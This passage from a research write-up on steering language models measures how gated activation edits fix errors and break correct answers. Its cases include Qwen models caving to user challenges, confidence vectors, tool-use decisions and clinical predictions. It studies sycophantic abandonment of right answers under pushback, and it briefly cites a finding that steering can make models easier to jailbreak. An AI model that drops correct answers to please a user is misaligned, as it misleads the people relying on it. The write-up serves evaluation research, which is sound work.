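| Qwen3-4B | 0.4 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0 | 1.5 |

For Qwen3-4B, the gate's errors limit the improvement, because the same edit gains 6.9 points with a perfect gate. For Qwen3-8B, the edit is too weak. At best it lowered caving from 4.8% to 3.2%, which amounts to about 1.1 points at a baseline of 70%. A perfect gate would add only half a point to what the real gates achieved.

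The result for Qwen3-4B is surprisingly poor, given that the gates predicted whether the first answer was right with an AUROC of 0.81. A gate of that quality might fire on 73% of right answers and 27% of wrong ones. If the answers it fired on were typical, the vector would save 2.9 points and lose 1.1, a net gain of 1.8 points, which is several times what Lee measured.

The likely explanation is that the model had often been unsure of the right answers it abandoned, since its confidence in its first answer predicted caving with an AUROC of about 0.75. A gate that estimates correctness will tend to mistake these answers for wrong ones, so it mainly protects answers the model would have kept anyway.

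In these tests, the model had to give its second answer without reasoning first. When unsteered Qwen3-4B could write up to 1,024 tokens before answering again, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, so the user's challenge raised accuracy by 5.7 points. An edit that kept the model from changing any answer would eliminate that gain.

Selective steering might work better with longer replies. When replies were cut short, a probe trained only to predict which wrong answers the model would correct also helped predict which right answers it would abandon. With full replies, the probe did not improve on predictions made from the model's confidence. Caving and correction may therefore have more separate causes when the model can finish its reasoning. Lee tested steering with free replies only on OLMo-2 7B, with a 256-token limit, and the learned vector did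 no better than a random one.

### Confidence in right and wrong answers

Reasoning models face a similar choice without any user pushing back, since after reaching an answer they can stop or go over it again. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied this in three 32-billion-parameter models in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. Each time a model proposed an answer, they had it rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They then computed a confidence vector by subtracting the mean activations for low ratings from those for high ratings. Adding this vector made the models stop sooner, and subtracting it made them reconsider more.

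One test used proposed answers that could plausibly change. The wrong ones came from questions that the model had answered correctly at some point in at least one attempt, and the right ones came from questions it had got wrong in at least one attempt. The model then continued four times from each proposal.

| Model | Confidence | Wrong answers recovered | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | lowered | 18% | 91% |
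| | unsteered | 16% | 93% |
| | raised | 11% | 96% |
| Qwen3 | lowered | 18% | 87% |
| | unsteered | 16% | 88% |
| | raised | 15% | 88% |
| R1 Distill Qwen | lowered | 19% | 87% |
| | unsteered | 17% | 91% |
| | raised | 14% | 94% |

Raising confidence generally preserved right answers but made recovery from wrong ones rarer, and lowering it did the reverse. In Olmo, raising confidence reduced recoveries from 42 to 28 out of 260 and breakages from 20 to 11 out of 272. At those rates, raising confidence improves accuracy only if more than about 62% of the answers are right to begin with. The differences are small, and four continuations of the same text are not independent, so this is weaker evidence of a trade-off than Lee's.

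Strong steering in either direction was harmful. In a larger test on 500 proposals, strongly raising Qwen's confidence broke 76 right answers and repaired 8 wrong ones, while strongly lowering it broke 209 and repaired 3.

Some answers also changed without steering. When Olmo continued again from the same 500 points, an average of about 8 right answers became wrong and 2 wrong ones became right. Gentle steering changed only a few more answers.

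The researchers also tried a very simple gate, which was to delay the steering. Steering Olmo gently from the first token shortened its answers by 15% and lowered its average accuracy on five benchmarks by 2.3 points. Waiting for 5,000 tokens reduced the accuracy loss to 0.7 points, but answers shortened by only half as much. The delay protects accuracy partly because answers that end before 5,000 tokens are never steered.

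### A good probe that does no better than chance

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) shortens models' reasoning by adding a fixed vector at paragraph breaks, which makes them less likely to stop and check their work. On the GSM8K maths problems, this cut the length of Qwen3-1.7B's answers by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. On harder competition problems, accuracy fell by 7.0 points from a baseline of 50%. A gate that allowed the useful checks and suppressed the rest might avoid that loss.

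To find out which checks were useful, Vitenko interrupted the model before and after each of 43,539 checks and forced it to give its current answer. Only 1.8% of the checks turned a wrong answer into a right one. Another 41.4% left a right answer unchanged, and 1.2% turned a right answer into a wrong one. In the remaining 55.6%, the answer was wrong before and after the check.

A probe predicted, with an AUROC of 0.84, whether a useful check was about to start. Whenever the probe's score was high enough, the gate switched steering off at that paragraph break and the next three. As a control, Vitenko switched steering off at the same share of breaks, about 28%, chosen at random.

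| Rule for switching steering off | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 86.75% | 20.1% |
| Random | 87.75% | 29.5% |

The difference in accuracy could be chance, but the probe clearly saved fewer tokens. Useful checks follow only about 0.5% of paragraph breaks. With a threshold that 10% of breaks exceed, the probe caught 36.6% of the useful checks, where random choice would catch 10%. The share of its firings that came just before a useful check was therefore only about

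0.366 × 0.005 / 0.10 = 0.018

or roughly 2%. Most of the other firings allowed checks that did not help, often a whole run of them. The gate kept twice as many useful checks as random choice did, but 2.6 times as many checks that left a right answer unchanged.

A more specific vector did not help either. Vitenko built one vector from useful checks and another from checks that changed nothing, and their cosine similarity was at least 0.98. As with right and wrong minus signs, the direction represents checking in general and does not distinguish the checks that help.

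### Three tests for a repair

In their tool-use experiments, Li and Li count an edit as a repair only if it moves wrong decisions to the correct action, it leaves already correct decisions intact, and there is enough data to support both conclusions.

The first requirement matters because their models choose among four actions rather than two. Suppose an edit makes a model ask for information instead of calling a flight-search tool. If the user forgot to name the departure city, the edit repairs an error. If the tool can't do what the user wants, the model should have declined, so the edit replaces one error with another. If the request was complete, the edit breaks a correct decision.

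In Phi-3.5-mini, the gate fired on 200 wrong decisions and the edit changed 153 of them, correcting 107 and replacing 46 with a different error. Those 46 changes don't affect accuracy, but they may matter to a user, since an unnecessary question usually does less harm than an unwanted action.

An edit can also seem to succeed when its net gain has little to do with the chosen direction. In Mistral-7B, the edit produced a net gain of 12 decisions, but random directions gained 29 on average and the reversed vector gained 19. Such models may overuse one action, so almost any push away from it repairs some errors. In Phi-3.5-mini, by contrast, the chosen direction gained 55 decisions and a random one only 14.

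Li and Li ran their full set of tests on three other models, with the edit, gate and pass criteria fixed in advance. The edit targeted cases where the model called a tool but should have declined. In the table, the net gain is the number of these errors the edit corrected minus the number of correct decisions it broke.

| Model | Net gain | Changed errors that became correct | Correct decisions broken, of those touched | Result |
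|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38 | 38 of 52 (73%) | 0 of 6 | passed |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 37 of 64 (58%) | 1 of 50 | failed |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16 | 17 of 27 (63%) | 1 of 11 | failed |

The first two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, have almost the same net gain, but only Qwen3-8B passed. To pass, the 95% confidence interval for the share of changed errors that became correct had to lie entirely above 50%. It ran from 60% to 85% for Qwen3-8B and from 46% to 70% for Qwen3-4B. Li and Li estimate that establishing a true share of 58% would take about 245 changed errors, nearly four times as many as Qwen3-4B had. Qwen3-4B therefore failed because the evidence was too weak, and the edit may still work.

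### Why the denominator matters

In Phi-3.5-mini, the gate fired on 93 of the 264 correct decisions (35%), and the edit broke 52 of those 93. The break rate was therefore 55.9% among the correct decisions the edit touched, but only 19.7% among all correct decisions. The overall rate measures the damage on this set of inputs, but it can be low just because the gate rarely fires, and the gate may fire more often on other inputs. If unfamiliar inputs doubled the share of correct decisions on which Phi's gate fires to 70%, and each firing were as risky as before, the edit would break 39% of correct decisions.

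Qwen3-8B is the most extreme case. Its gate fired on only 6 of 211 correct decisions, and none of them broke. Li and Li had chosen the overall break rate as their criterion in advance. With zero breaks in 211 decisions, the true overall rate is below 1.4% with 95% confidence. But zero breaks in 6 is compatible with a rate as high as 39% among decisions where the gate fired.

Ruling out a break rate above 5% would take at least 59 touched decisions with no breakages, because if the true rate were 5%, the chance of seeing none in 59 would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. None of the three models had that many, and Li and Li acknowledge that none of their results meets this stricter standard.

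### A case where selection helped

The gate was still clearly useful in several of Li and Li's models. Removing it from Qwen3-4B left repairs at 37 but raised breakages from 1 to 6. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, the edit had a larger net gain without the gate (94 decisions) than with it (79).

Stronger evidence that selection can help comes from *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, the clinical study that reports fix rate, break rate and net gain. Llama-3.1-8B read hospital discharge summaries and decided whether each patient had a given disease, for 16 diseases. The method, TGS, converts the activation at each layer into scores for "yes" and "no", as if that layer were the last. It then compares an early layer with the final one:

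- If both favour the same answer and the lead has grown by more than a set amount, TGS pushes toward that answer.
- If both favour "yes" but the lead has not grown enough, it pushes toward "no".
- In all other cases, including when the layers disagree, it does nothing.

Pushing toward an answer that the layers already favour can repair an error only if the model writes something else, as it did in most of the wrong predictions of the first type. TGS makes this push by changing the final scores of the two answers without changing the activations, so it is evidence for selective correction in general rather than for activation editing.

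The next table compares TGS with three changes to the prompt and two activation methods. Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) adds a fixed vector to every answer, and FairSteer adds one only when a probe detects bias. Both needed 30% of the documents for training, so the last three rows use the remaining 70%.

| Method | Documents | Fix rate | Break rate | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGS | all | 17.7% | 1.3% | +201 |
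| Prompt: use clinical findings only | all | 12.9% | 2.8% | −126 |
| Prompt: be objective | all | 20.5% | 3.6% | −83 |
| Prompt: reason step by step | all | 35.7% | 47.5% | −6,206 |
| TGS | 70% | 17.7% | 1.2% | +146 |
| CAA | 70% | 2.0% | 0.3% | +3 |
| FairSteer | 70% | 11.0% | 1.5% | +19 |

The prompt to reason step by step has the highest fix rate and by far the worst result. CAA has the lowest break rate but repairs almost nothing. A reader who saw only one of the two rates would choose the wrong method. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CAA and FairSteer, because they learned from examples designed to remove the influence of the patient's gender, while the table covers every kind of error.

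At these rates, a net gain of 201 over about 17,200 predictions implies that the model was right about 87% of the time before correction, and that TGS repaired roughly 395 answers and broke roughly 195. At the same rates, TGS would break more answers than it repaired if the model were already right more than 93% of the time. On Qwen3-8B, where it repaired 22.3% of errors and broke only 0.2% of right answers, that limit would be about 99%.

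Applying the same push to every document lowered accuracy at all four strengths the researchers tried in each direction. The weakest push toward "yes" repaired 219 answers and broke 274. In another test, they applied TGS's correction to every document, which raised the break rate among correct "yes" answers from 0.1% to 6.4%. That test leaves out correct "no" answers, where nearly all of TGS's own breakages must have occurred, since its break rate is 1.3% overall but only 0.1% among correct "yes" answers.

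Choosing a steering strength also requires measuring both the fix rate and the break rate. Doubling the strength of TGS raised the fix rate from 17.7% to 29.7%, but the break rate rose from 1.3% to 4.3% and the net gain fell from 201 to 21.

TGS also did not help with every disease. It had a net gain of 77 correct answers for diabetes but a net loss of 39 for venous insufficiency, where it repaired 4.0% of errors and broke 5.4% of correct answers. Five of the 16 diseases had net losses, totalling 106 answers. Switching TGS off for those five would have raised the overall gain from 201 to 307. That figure is too optimistic as a forecast because it depends on choosing the diseases from the test results, but the same choice could be made using separate validation data.

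### A protocol for testing a repair

Tests on ordinary inputs can also miss damage that appears only under attack: Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, found that steering can preserve general abilities and refusals of plainly harmful requests yet make a model easier to jailbreak. For over-correction itself, a basic test needs five things:

1. **Paired outputs.** Run the same questions with and without the intervention, and let the model write answers as long as it would in real use. If it chooses tokens at random, run the unsteered model twice to see how many answers change on their own.
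2. **Both rates, with counts.** Report the fix rate and the break rate, and give the break rate both for all correct answers and for those on which the gate fired. If the answer can be wrong in several ways, count how many errors merely turn into other errors.
3. **A random-direction control.** Send several random vectors of the same size through the same gate. To test the gate, keep the real vector and choose the same share of answers or tokens at random.
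4. **A realistic baseline accuracy.** Use the mix of right and wrong answers that the model produces in the intended application. If the test set has a different mix, calculate the baseline F/(F + B) at which gains and losses balance, and check that the application falls below it.
5. **A no-intervention option.** Use separate validation data to decide whether to steer at all, for each type of task, and keep the unsteered model wherever the data do not show a clear net gain.
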